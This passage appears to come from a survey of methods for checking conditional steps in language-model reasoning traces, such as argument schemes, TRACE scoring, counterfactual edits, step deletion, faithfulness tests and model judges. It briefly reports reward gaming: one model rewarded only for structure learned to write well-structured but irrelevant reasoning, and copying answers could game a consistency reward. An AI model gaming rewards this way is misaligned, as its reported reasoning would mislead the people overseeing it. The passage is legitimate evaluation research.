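A step can be revised in response to these questions. If the owner has a backup battery, step (1) needs an exception. If the power came back at midnight, the claim should be that the ice cream softened during the night, since it might have been hard again by morning.

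Step (5) recommends an action, so it raises different questions, starting with what the advice is meant to achieve. If the aim is to protect customers' health, we can ask whether throwing the ice cream away does that and whether a cheaper precaution would work as well. The step about the insurer appeals to a rule, so we can ask whether the policy contains that rule, whether the rule covers this case, and whether an exclusion applies.

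Language models can write such questions but are worse at choosing among them. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry in a competition to generate critical questions about speeches from political debates. One small open model proposed eight questions per speech, and another picked three. Automatic scoring rated 59.3% of the picks useful and left almost a quarter unrated. Picking at random gave 55.9%, and a perfect selector would have reached 93.5%, so there were nearly always enough good questions to choose from. Newer models may well choose better. A checker who has identified the scheme can avoid having to choose by asking every question listed for it.

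Favero and colleagues also found that schemes work best as a supplement. In another test, 56.5% of the selected questions were useful when the prompt included the schemes and 57.7% when it didn't, but combining questions from both prompts raised the figure to 62.4%.

### Scoring the form of a trace

Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, turned Toulmin's parts into an automatic score for whole traces. Their software splits a trace into sentences, and a small classifier gives each sentence any of eight labels that fit. Six are Toulmin's parts. The other two come from the psychology of how people keep track of their own thinking: *monitoring*, where the model checks its progress, and *evaluation*, where it judges the quality of its reasoning. The score is:

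TRACE = 0.7 × state validity + 0.3 × transition coherence

State validity measures how well each sentence's labels match a list of approved combinations, such as a claim alone or data with a warrant. For each combination, the software divides the number of labels it shares with the sentence by the number that appear in either. It keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages these scores over all sentences. A claim alone scores 1, a claim with a qualifier scores 0.5, and a sentence labeled only as monitoring or rebuttal scores 0.

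Transition coherence depends on the order of the labels. Moving from data or a warrant to a claim counts as good, and moving from monitoring to a qualifier counts as bad. Most other moves are neutral.

transition coherence = ½ × ((good − bad) / all transitions + 1)

Neither formula depends on what the sentences are about. In the argument "The freezer is serviced yearly. So the café opened on time today," if the classifier labels the first sentence as data and the second as a claim, state validity is 1. The only transition is good, so transition coherence and the total are also 1, the highest possible score. The argument "The power was out for six hours. So the ice cream probably softened" is much better but scores lower. The word "probably" adds a qualifier, which lowers state validity to 0.75 and limits the total to at most 0.825.

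Kim and Yang say that TRACE measures structure, not factual correctness. They didn't test missing-link conditionals, but one of their training experiments comes close. When they rewarded a small model only for its TRACE score and the length of its reasoning, it learned to write "well-structured but factually irrelevant reasoning". Adding a reward for correct answers reduced the problem. With all three rewards, the model solved 84.7% of grade-school math problems in a test set, compared with 77.9% when they rewarded only correctness and length. The score seems useful in training as long as something else checks the content.

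The main evidence for TRACE is its correlation with accuracy. Kim and Yang scored 26,320 traces that seven models wrote for 39 benchmarks, and compared each model's average score on each benchmark with its accuracy there. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is far higher than for simple measures such as the length of the trace, but there are reasons to discount it:

- Difficulty could explain much of it, since models probably both hesitate more and make more mistakes on hard questions. When the questions are the same, the more accurate model doesn't always score higher. On the grade-school problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.701 with 95% of its answers correct, while Qwen Turbo averaged 0.620 with 99% correct.
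- The difference between individual traces is small. Traces with correct answers scored between 0.04 and 0.07 higher on average than traces with wrong ones, depending on the subject.
- Kim and Yang tried many lists of good and bad transitions and kept the one that correlated best with accuracy, which probably inflates the result.

The labels are uncertain too. Three researchers labelled 400 sentences by hand, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.672. Kim and Yang then scored the classifier against the human labels using F1, which combines precision and recall. The classifier did best on qualifiers (0.821) and worst on warrants (0.547), missing almost half of the sentences that people had labelled as warrants. Kim and Yang explain that qualifiers have obvious marker words, whereas warrants are easy to confuse with neighbouring categories.

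That is a serious weakness for checking conditionals, which depend most on their warrants. Even a perfect classifier would label only the sentences in a trace, so it could not show that steps (1) and (5) omit their warrants.

Two of Kim and Yang's examples show that the scores can be misleading. In one, a trace scored 0.86 even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet had wrongly assumed that oxygen reacts faster in acidic solutions, built a tidy argument on that assumption and chosen the wrong answer.

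The other example is a question about a 22-year-old man who has been withdrawn for six weeks and says that aliens send him messages through the television. GPT-OSS-20B correctly chose schizophreniform disorder. It ruled out a brief reactive psychosis because nothing stressful had happened, and schizophrenia because six weeks was too short. The two sentences that ruled these out each got a state validity of 0, and the whole trace scored 0.42. Kim and Yang interpret the low score as a sign of unreliable reasoning. But one critical question about a diagnosis is what else could explain the symptoms, and these two sentences answer it.

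### Having the model defend its reasons

Instead of labelling an argument, a checker can question the model that wrote it. Mothilal and colleagues did this with explanations of why a comment is or isn't toxic. Each reason that a model gives for calling a comment toxic relies on a conditional, such as "if a comment attacks someone personally, it is toxic". Their test, Argument-based Consistency, has three stages:

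1. The model says whether the comment is toxic and lists its reasons.
2. The model sees those reasons again and says whether it needs any more, either from the comment or from outside knowledge.
3. If it called the comment toxic, it sees each reason separately and says whether that reason would be enough. If it called the comment non-toxic, it sees the list with one reason removed and says whether something is missing.

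The third stage relies on the fact that one kind of harm is enough for a verdict of toxic, while a verdict of harmless requires ruling out every kind.

The researchers tested three Llama models and one Ministral model on 1,024 comments from each of five datasets. The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, affirmed its full list of reasons more than 90% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B said its list was sufficient for roughly half of the comments, yet it added further reasons at least 80% of the time. All four models did badly at recognising that a single reason was enough. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.36 and the others averaged at most 0.10.

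Low scores on this measure don't always indicate bad reasoning. A model might reasonably think that a mildly rude tone isn't enough to make a comment toxic, but that a rude tone combined with a personal attack is. Mothilal and colleagues count that as a failure because their definition of toxicity makes each reason sufficient on its own. The models are also small or old by current standards, and some often ignored the question and repeated that the text was toxic.

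The test is weaker on relevance. Its measure of how well the reasons support the verdict gives a weight of 0.8 to the model's confidence in the words it generated and 0.2 to the similarity in meaning between the reason and the comment. A reason on the right topic that the model generated with high confidence could therefore score well without supporting the verdict. Mothilal and colleagues also assume that the premises are acceptable and don't test them. The third stage is the most useful for checking conditionals, and it needs no special software. A checker could ask the café model whether softness alone is enough to justify throwing ice cream away, then ask again about a tub that softened for ten minutes.

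In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) tested models with critical questions matched to their own arguments. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly correct answer. For each response, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the argument's scheme and rewrote its critical questions to fit the dilemma. The tested model then answered the questions, and two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored the answers for acceptability, relevance and grounds (sufficiency). The researchers did this separately for the reasoning before the verdict and the justification after it, except for GPT-5.4, whose reasoning is encrypted.

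The judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed at least one criterion, and a person settled the rest. About 18% of defences failed. The agreement is good but less impressive than it looks, because judges who each failed 18% of defences at random would have agreed about 70% of the time.

Failure rates ranged from 1.0% for GPT-5.4 to 54.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and almost all the failures were for insufficient grounds. Fewer than 0.5% of any model's defences failed on relevance. Models may rarely give irrelevant reasons when they discuss moral dilemmas, or the judges may rarely notice them. The experiment included no deliberately irrelevant arguments, so its results don't show which explanation is right. Anyone who uses this method to look for missing links should first add some arguments with known missing links and check whether the judges catch them.

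Defences that scored low on grounds were about as long as the others, but they used words like "might" and "perhaps" about 50% more often. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring detects when a model has narrowed its claim, but not whether it should have. Like TRACE, this method can penalise a qualifier that the argument needed. In the café example, a model that learned about the backup battery and replied that the ice cream might have stayed frozen would be reasoning well.

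A model can repair its argument while defending it, so a good defence doesn't prove that the original argument was good. For every model whose reasoning the researchers could read, the justification used a different scheme from the reasoning in at least 20% of dilemmas. If the café model answered a question about step (1) by saying that freezers warm by 2 °C an hour without power, it would be adding backing that isn't in the trace. A checker should record whether each answer points to something in the trace or introduces a new premise.

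### Filling in missing premises

Most arguments leave some premises unstated. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 3,175 arguments from newspapers, debating handbooks, websites and language models as explicit lists of premises and conclusions. On average, an argument had about eight premises, and 41% of them were implicit. A checker who refused to add unstated premises would therefore reject many reasonable arguments, including step (1).

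Their software first looks for fallacies, then has a language model write out the premises and the conclusion and translate them into logic. A solver tests whether the conclusion follows and removes premises that no proof uses. A model judge then compares the result with the original text to see whether each premise is accurate and whether anything is missing or unnecessary. If the reconstruction fails, the software sends it back for revision.

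All of the resulting reconstructions were valid because the software enforces validity, compared with 80.8% of those that GPT-5.2 wrote from a prompt alone. A valid reconstruction can still be unfaithful to the original, and a model judge rated the software's versions as more faithful than GPT-5.2's only 51% of the time, excluding ties.

Learning to reconstruct arguments helped some small models judge them. Ryu and colleagues trained a base model with 4 billion parameters on the reconstructions before training it on other tasks. Its score for deciding whether legal arguments were correct rose from 47 to 59 out of 100. But with this training, a model of the same size that had already learned to follow instructions fell from 65 to 62 on that task.

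The software makes an uncertain argument valid by adding the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true", fitted to the case. This makes any argument valid, however bad. For "The freezer is serviced yearly, so the café opened on time today", the added premise is step (3). The reconstruction then passes the logical test because its added premise is the conditional that the checker was supposed to judge. Somebody still has to decide whether that premise is acceptable, as with the premises that VeriCoT adds.

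### When charity supplies the link

Philosophers use the principle of charity, which means reading an argument in its strongest sensible form before criticising it. This prevents trivial objections, such as rejecting step (1) because the model didn't explain how freezers work. But when checkers are judging whether the model gave a good reason, reading charitably can lead them to replace the model's reasoning with their own.

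Automatic systems can have this habit built in. The engine in *ReviewScore* (2025) reconstructs criticisms from peer reviews of AI papers, and its instructions tell the model judge to "prefer the strongest sensible reading of ambiguous passages". When Ryu and colleagues, who later extended the engine, tried it on other kinds of argument, it turned 80.6% of inductive arguments, which generalise from examples, into deductive ones. It also misstated premises in 44.2% of its reconstructions, sometimes by making them too general. In their illustration, "This medicine reduces cold symptoms" becomes "All medicines reduce cold symptoms".

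A language model can link almost any two statements if a prompt asks it to, so a link produced on request means little. One example comes from *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026), which studies arguments with unstated premises, such as "the forecast predicts rain, so take an umbrella". To test their software, Feng and Hunter used a single prompt to have a model write two short chains of reasoning from the same premise, one leading to the claim and the other to something neutral or contradictory.

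A checker can use the same trick as a test. For step (3), a model might generate the explanation that owners who look after their equipment are also punctual. If asked to connect a yearly service with opening late, it might generate the explanation that the engineer comes in the morning and delays the opening. Nothing in the trace supports one explanation over the other, so neither should count as the model's reason.

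For step (1), a model could also argue for the opposite conclusion by suggesting that a well-insulated freezer stays cold for six hours. Here the checker has evidence to judge by, because the ice cream in this café softened in nine out of ten long power cuts. A checker should accept an added premise when it has support apart from the step it was added to defend. Temperature records support the rule about freezers, but the only reason to believe that yearly servicing makes cafés open on time is that step (3) depends on it.

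It also helps to judge the step twice, once as written and once with the added premises, and to record who supplied each premise. If the second verdict is better, the checker can report that the step is supported provided those premises hold. Later steps may show whether the model was relying on them. If the café model goes on to calculate how fast the freezer warmed, it was probably using a rule about freezers all along. Asking the model is less informative because it may give whatever premise the argument needs.

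Step (5) shows why the condition matters. The literal rule, that all softened ice cream should be thrown away, is too strict. A charitable checker might replace it with the rule that ice cream should be thrown away if it has been soft for several hours. That rule is more reasonable, but it supports the advice only if the ice cream was soft for that long, which the trace never establishes. The owner would need to find out how long it was soft before emptying the freezer.

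## Testing a conditional step by changing its antecedent or removing it

A checker can also experiment on a conditional step in two ways. To test the claim, the checker changes the antecedent, holds everything else fixed, and sees whether the model changes the consequent as it should. For step (1) of the café trace, the checker would tell the model that the power stayed on all night and ask whether the ice cream would still have softened. To test the model, the checker alters or deletes the step, lets the model finish the trace, and sees whether the answer changes. For step (1), the checker would delete the sentence about a six-hour power cut and see whether the model still names a power cut as the cause.

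Researchers call both the claim test and the model test counterfactual, which makes them easy to confuse. A step can pass either test and fail the other.

### Reading a barometer and moving its needle

There are two ways to change an antecedent, and they can give opposite results. Suppose a barometer falls on 20 days in 100. A storm follows on 16 of those 20 days, but on only 4 of the other 80. The probability of a storm is 0.80 if the barometer falls and 0.05 if it doesn't, so the difference, ΔP, is 0.75. This makes "If the barometer falls, a storm is coming" look like an excellent conditional.

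Now suppose the barometer's owner sets the needle by hand each morning. Storms still come on 20 days in 100, wherever the needle points. Low air pressure normally moves the needle and also brings the storm, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the pressure.

| | Chance of a storm, needle falls | Chance of a storm, needle stays up |
|---|---|---|
| The owner reads the needle | 0.80 | 0.05 |
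| The owner sets the needle | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Statisticians call setting the needle an intervention and write it as do(A), so the second row gives P(B|do(A)) and P(B|do(not-A)). The conditional is still useful to an owner deciding whether to bring in the outdoor tables, even though holding the needle up would not prevent the storm.

Changing the antecedent while holding everything else fixed is an intervention, because the air pressure is one of the things held fixed. Good steps that argue from evidence will often fail such a test. For example, a flashing oven clock is good evidence of a power cut, even though resetting the clock doesn't undo the cut. Diagnosis consists largely of these steps because it reasons from effects to causes.

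The checker should therefore decide what the step is for before writing the question. If the trace uses the step to predict or diagnose, the question can begin "Suppose you learned that the barometer was steady", which lets the model also revise its estimate of the air pressure. If the trace uses the step to recommend an action or explain a cause, the question should begin "Suppose someone held the needle steady." A model that gives the same chance of a storm in both cases has probably mistaken evidence for a cause.

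### Changing the antecedent and changing it back

After changing the antecedent, the checker needs to know what the new answer should be. Writing an answer key for every altered question takes a lot of work. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, avoid it with a method called double counterfactual consistency:

1. The model answers the original question.
2. It makes a change to the question and answers the changed version.
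3. It makes a second change that undoes the first, and answers again.
4. The checker compares the first and third answers, which should match because the question is the same again.

In the earlier freezer calculation, warming by 2 °C an hour from −18 °C gives −6 °C after six hours. If the model changes the rate to 3 °C an hour, the answer becomes 0 °C. If it then restores the original rate, the answer should return to −6 °C. A question scores 1 if the first and third answers match and 0 if they don't. A model's consistency is its average score.

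Lin and colleagues tested small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. On grade-school maths problems, most models were accurate more often than they were consistent. Lin and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised many of these problems and so could answer them correctly without being able to handle a change. On questions about short Python functions, consistency was generally higher than accuracy, and on competition maths both were low.

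Some of the low scores could also be due to editing errors, because the model has to write both changes itself. In the failed traces that Lin and colleagues describe, models typically made their mistake when undoing the first change. One small Llama model repeated the change instead of reversing it. A checker who writes the changes for the model can remove this source of error.

High scores can also be misleading, because the method never checks the second answer. A model that ignores the change and answers −6 °C three times gets a perfect score. The model can also copy the first answer into the third, since all three appear in one continuous text. When Lin and colleagues used the score as a reward in training, they had to stop early to prevent models from learning that the first and last answers should always match. Running the three questions separately makes copying harder but takes more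 computation. The checker can also compare the second answer with the first. They should differ when the change matters and match when it is irrelevant, such as a new colour for the freezer.

The method can also improve answers. Lin and colleagues had models retry until the first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. This substantially raised accuracy on grade-school problems with an added conditional that changed the correct answer. On the original problems, it did little or no better than showing the model worked examples.

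### Why a consistent model can be wrong

Lin and colleagues note that a model can answer the original question wrongly and still be consistent. They treat this as an advantage because it separates a model's ability to handle changes from its accuracy, but it is a serious limitation when checking a conditional step.

Suppose a model uses the rule that yearly servicing makes cafés open on time. It predicts that a café with a serviced freezer will open on time. If it is then told that the service didn't happen, it predicts a late opening, and if it is told that the service did happen, it returns to its first answer. The model passes the test even though its rule is false, and it would pass even if the checker required the second answer to change. A model that correctly treated servicing as irrelevant to opening times would predict an on-time opening in all three cases, which would show the missing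 link in step (3).

The test therefore shows what rule the model applies. To find out whether the rule is true, the checker needs other evidence, such as the café's records, a calculation or an expert's opinion.

An unchanged consequent is also ambiguous, because the model may not have reasoned from the new antecedent. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) examines reasoning from premises that conflict with known facts. The sentences that most influenced the answer tended to be those that recalled facts or expressed uncertainty. When a prompt had the model first state that the premises were counterfactual, the influence shifted to planning and calculation, and accuracy improved. A checker can similarly have the model restate the changed antecedent before it answers.

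### Scoring the links in a what-if answer

Many counterfactual questions, such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?", have no single correct answer. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 such questions and scored the individual links in models' answers. They used GPT-5.4 to split each answer into claims and label the relations between them. They kept the relations labelled as a cause, condition, result or consequence, and had GPT-5.4 accept or reject each one.

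The judge accepts a link only if the answer contains both claims and a statement that one depends on the other, and the direction of the dependence is clear. One event merely following another doesn't count. The score is the share of links the judge accepts. If an answer about the café contained four causal links and the judge accepted three, the answer would score 75%.

| Model | Science and technology | History and society | All questions |
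|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 57.4% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.1% | 57.7% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4% | 52.3% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 64.9% | 49.4% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 49.5% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 57.7% | 49.6% | 54.1% |

The last column includes some questions that combine both fields. Wang and colleagues also looked at the answers with an overall score below 60. Unsupported or missing links were the most common fault in these answers for every model, appearing in 49% to 70% of them. GPT-5.5 drifted from the counterfactual premise in 14.5% of its low-scoring answers, and the other models did so in 30% to 39% of theirs.

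Some of the rejected links may be the software's mistakes rather than the model's. People who checked the extracted links judged between 89% and 92% of them to be valid. The link scores correlated with human scores at 0.81, compared with 0.92 between different people's scores.

The bigger problem for our purposes is that a step can pass by stating a connection that doesn't exist. By the stated criteria, the judge should accept "The freezer wasn't serviced, so the café would have opened late" because it contains two clear claims and says that one depends on the other. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures coherence and support in the text, not truth about the world. They also grade each answer against a rubric of mechanisms and constraints, which could catch some false links. The link score is most useful for finding places where an answer moves from one claim to another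 without stating a connection.

### Altering or deleting the step

The model test is older. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut traces short after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. If that answer matched the one the model gave after the full trace, the remaining sentences had made no difference. The trace changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. They also planted mistakes in traces and let the model continue from there.

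Cutting a trace short can mislead us about which sentences matter, because the model cannot continue reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared this method with letting the model finish from just before and just after a sentence, much as Du and colleagues did. They ran the model 100 times from each point and measured how much the distribution of final answers changed. They ignored reruns in which the model replaced the sentence with one of similar meaning.

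Bogdan and colleagues found that calculations seemed to matter most when they forced the model to answer immediately, but plans and reconsideration of earlier steps mattered more when they let it finish reasoning. A model that has settled on a plan will usually redo a deleted calculation. They analysed 20 traces on ten competition maths problems, all from one model with 14 billion parameters.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) define two measures based on this kind of experiment in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A whole trace is sufficient to the extent that giving it to the model would turn a wrong answer into a right one. In practice, they count a trace as sufficient if it reaches the correct answer, whereas in informal logic premises are sufficient only if they justify the conclusion. A step in a successful trace is necessary to the extent that replacing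 it would make the trace fail.

To estimate necessity, they replace the step with something different in meaning, have a model write the rest several times, and use another model to judge each result:

necessity of a step ≈ 1 − (share of reruns that still succeed)

If eight of ten reruns succeed without step (1), its necessity is 0.2. The software deletes steps whose necessity falls below a chosen threshold. With one version of the method, traces on grade-school problems shrank from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. The software must be given the correct answer, so the rise doesn't show what would happen in ordinary use. On competition problems, traces shrank only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. This doesn't show that nearly every step was necessary, because the software shortens only traces that reach the correct answer, and only about one in six did.

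Necessity can also be low for a good step if the trace contains another good reason for the answer. Suppose the café owner reports both a flashing oven clock and a text from the electricity company about a power cut. Deleting only one piece of evidence leaves the model's answer at yes, so both steps score close to zero. Deleting both shows that the answer depends on having at least one.

### Planting a wrong argument

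Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, insert a whole argument instead of changing one step. For each of 7,186 problems, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a particular wrong answer. Han and colleagues placed it at the start of the tested model's reasoning, as though the model had written it, and let the model continue. They used only cases in which the planted argument disagreed with the model's own reasoning. To count as faithful, a model had to meet three conditions:

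- Without the planted argument, its reasoning and answer agreed.
- With the planted argument, they also agreed with each other and with the argument, unless the model openly said what was wrong and changed course.
- The planted argument changed the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer.

Twelve open models failed 49.7% of the time. The best, Qwen3-32B, met all three conditions in 73% of cases, and the worst, Magistral Small, in 26%. Models did better on legal questions (70%) than on maths (28%) or code (24%). Most failures came from inconsistency after the planted argument. For example, a model might start from the error and then give the right answer without rejecting the error.

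Under the third condition, a model fails if it spots the planted error, explains it and returns to its original conclusion, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed. Most people would call that good reasoning. Such cases can't account for most of the failures, since inconsistency was the more common fault, but they make the overall figure hard to interpret.

After allowing for differences between models and tasks, Han and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between accuracy and faithfulness, which could easily be due to chance. A model that consistently followed the planted argument would count as faithful on this measure but give the wrong answer.

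A changed answer can also overstate how much the model relied on its own step, because the model may go along with the edited text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text edits with changes to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They either edited the word the model had written at a step, or left the text alone and replaced the activations at that point in the trace. Their questions were chains of two to six lookups about invented words, so they could predict the answer each change should produce.

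For Qwen3-4B, editing the text produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases, and replacing the activations produced it in 76.9%. Replacing activations at random places elsewhere in the trace produced it in only 11.3%. The model therefore used most of its stated steps, though somewhat less often than the text edits suggest. Part of the gap may come from the limits of replacing activations, which produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time even when Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane applied it to the relevant fact in the question.

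The smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied on its steps less as questions got longer. Replacing activations changed its answer as predicted in 68% of cases with two lookups and in 30% with six. Both models are small, and looking up invented facts is much simpler than most reasoning.

### Placebo edits and the choice of answers to count

A model that changes its answer after any edit would look faithful in a test that used only relevant edits. The test therefore also needs placebo edits, which keep the meaning the same and so should not change the answer. If relevant edits change the answer 40% of the time and placebo edits change it 30% of the time, most of the apparent effect comes from general instability.

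Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, build this comparison into a test with three conditions. Consider a task in which a is 3 + 4 and the answer is twice a:

| Condition | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | The original task | 14 |
| Intervention | The same task with a set to 10 | 20 |
| Placebo | The same task with a renamed | 14 |

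A program computes the correct answer for each condition. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) similarly uses tasks where a fixed rule, such as adding up the marks in a rubric, determines how each edit should affect the answer. Few everyday conditionals have such a rule.

Pan and Pan give the model each condition as a separate task, so it writes a new trace every time. They directly observe whether the model recalculates when a value changes. Although they describe this as a test of faithfulness, it is closer to the claim test than to deleting one of the model's own steps. They used the placebo to validate the tasks and don't report placebo results for each model.

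In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that renaming a function's inputs, which should have made no difference, changed how often a model misdescribed the function. Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function that took two numbers called "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. In the original response, it said 2 to 9. When they renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, although the function worked exactly as before. Gemma had apparently relied on a conditional like "if the inputs are called max and min, the results lie between them".

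Pan and Pan are mainly concerned with which answers researchers count. Some studies measure faithfulness only on questions that the model originally answered correctly. This selects an unusual group of traces, though it seems sensible because a change to a trace that was already wrong is hard to interpret. The table gives the results for GLM-5.3 on 1,000 arithmetic tasks, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

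| Answer to the original task | Tasks | Correct after the intervention | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 515 | 299 | 58.1% |
| Wrong | 485 | 208 | 42.9% |
| All | 1,000 | 507 | 50.7% |

Someone who counted only the correct answers would report 58.1% instead of 50.7%, an overestimate of 7.4 percentage points. The general formula is:

overestimate = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

C is 1 if the original answer is correct, and A is 1 if the model responds correctly to the intervention. The covariance, Cov(A, C), measures how much the two vary together. If they are unrelated, the overestimate is zero. It is also zero if the model answers every original question correctly, because then there are no questions to exclude.

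Correct answers and correct recalculations go together partly because tasks with more operations make both harder. Keeping only correct answers therefore favours the easy tasks. Differences in the number of operations accounted for about 43% of GLM-5.3's overestimate, and Pan and Pan could not attribute the rest. Shortcuts could also cause a bias, because a model can answer the original question correctly by guessing or copying a cue and then fail when the cue no longer fits. Pan and Pan detected no shortcuts in their main tests. Three other models also had overestimates, ranging from 1.6 to 6.0 points, but two of these were small enough to be due to chance.

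Pan and Pan recommend using all the traces whenever we can tell how the model should respond to an intervention. Yu and colleagues' measure of necessity applies only to traces that reach the correct answer. In the café example, it couldn't be used to evaluate the steps behind a mistaken diagnosis, which are often the ones a checker most wants to understand.

### Whether attention reveals the links

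Deleting steps and rerunning the model is slow, so it would be convenient to measure inside the model how much one step depends on another. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text as they write each word. Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the model's predictions for the words of each later sentence changed. A large change suggests that the later sentence depends on the blocked one.

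The scores from blocking attention agreed only weakly with the links that Bogdan and colleagues found by rerunning the model. The correlation averaged 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial because blocking attention measures only direct effects, while rerunning the model also captures indirect ones.

Lee and colleagues then compared the attention-blocking scores with the textual links in their ReasoningFlow graphs. On competition maths traces from QwQ-32B, the scores predicted those links better than chance, but little better than a rule that picked the nearest earlier steps. Distance between steps therefore explained most of the agreement, because steps usually follow from something the model has just written.

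This result may occur because the model uses earlier text in a way that doesn't match the written argument, or because blocking attention is too crude to show what the model uses. The automatic textual links also contain many errors, which could contribute to the result. Whichever explanation is right, a checker shouldn't use attention-blocking scores to find a step's premises, or treat a stated "therefore" as evidence of what the model relied on.

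Other internal measurements have also been less helpful than running the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of three tools for interpreting activations than with the transcript alone. Descriptions from one of the tools usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

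### When the claim test and the model test disagree

The claim test helps assess support if the checker compares the model's responses with an outside standard, while the model test helps assess faithfulness.

Bad steps often have no visible effect on the answer. Lee and colleagues traced errors through their textual links and found that 79.6% had no path to the final answer, 14.4% fed into a wrong answer and 6.0% into a correct one. These links show which steps the written argument depends on, which may differ from what the model used to reach its answer.

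The two tests give different results in the earlier case, where the café opened late and the model concluded from step (3) that the freezer had missed its yearly service. Step (3) fails the claim test if the model, when asked directly, gives the café the same 98% chance of opening on time with or without the service, and the café's records match this.

In the model test, the checker has the model finish the trace ten times with step (3) and ten times with a remark about the weather in its place. Suppose the model concludes that the freezer missed its service in nine of the runs with the step and in one of the runs without it. The model clearly relied on step (3), so this part of the trace is faithful even though the step is unsupported. The owner should ignore the advice, and a developer who wants to prevent the mistake knows which step to correct.

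## Using people and model judges to rate conditional steps

Most of the checks described so far depend partly on judgement. A solver can test a formula, but a person or a model judge has to decide whether six hours without power would soften ice cream. Researchers also test automatic checkers against human ratings, so mistakes in the ratings carry over into the checkers.

### What raters see

A rater can see the step alone, the step with its premise set, or the whole trace. As with automatic checkers, the step alone usually leaves out information the rater needs, and the whole trace can include information that shouldn't affect the rating. For example, if the trace ends with the electricity company confirming a power cut, raters may approve step (2), even though the confirmation doesn't strengthen the inference from soft ice cream.

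*What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges that saw only the question and the earlier steps with judges that saw the whole solution. On grade-school maths problems, hiding the later steps raised the small model Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at spotting incorrect steps from 63% to 90%, but GPT-4o's only from 90% to 93%. Neither model got noticeably better at judging whether a step followed from the ones before it, which is the question closest to support.

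A judge's accuracy also depends on whether it rates one step or searches a whole solution for a fault. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) replaced one step with an illogical one in each of 450 sound solutions to maths problems. When o4-mini saw the earlier steps and judged the next one, it caught 92.0% of the planted steps and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the originals. When it searched the whole solution for a fault, it picked the right step 68.0% of the time and reported a fault in 40.4% of the sound solutions.

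A whole solution offers more chances for a false alarm than a single step, so a higher false-alarm rate is expected for whole solutions (40.4%, against 10.4% for single steps). The median solution had 13 steps. If a judge wrongly flagged each step with a probability of 10.4%, independently of the others, it would find fault with about 76% of sound 13-step solutions. The better reason to ask about one step at a time is that the judge often noticed a fault without locating it.

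These results are another reason to show a conditional step with only its premise set and the suppositions in force. The correct answer should also stay hidden. The rating form in *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning from documents, highlights the correct answer next to the trace, which could make raters lenient towards steps that lead to it. But the form usefully requires raters who reject a step to choose an error category, explain the error and say how confident they are.

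Raters also need a way to decline to judge a step. *ARBOR* (2026) describes a system for finding failures in long traces. Four language researchers saw each flagged step with its neighbours and could answer "undecided". They confirmed 110 of the 176 cases they decided. If the form had forced a choice, that figure would have included guesses.

### Which question they answer

Raters who are asked "Is this a good step?" have to choose their own standard. The table shows how much the verdicts on three café steps depend on the question raters are asked.

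| Question | Step (1): power cut, so soft ice cream | Step (2): soft ice cream, so power cut | Step (3): yearly service, so opened on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is the consequent if the antecedent holds? | 90% | 32% | 98% |
| Is the antecedent a reason for the consequent? | Yes, a strong one | Yes, but not enough | No |
| Does the consequent follow with certainty? | No | No | No |
| Is the conditional acceptable? | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |

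Raters asked whether each step is valid would have to reject all three, including the good one. Asking whether each step is acceptable gives sensible verdicts here, but the relevance experiments described earlier found that acceptability judgments mix likelihood with relevance. If a rater answers "not acceptable", we can't tell whether the consequent is unlikely or the antecedent is irrelevant to it, but we could if we asked about likelihood and relevance separately.

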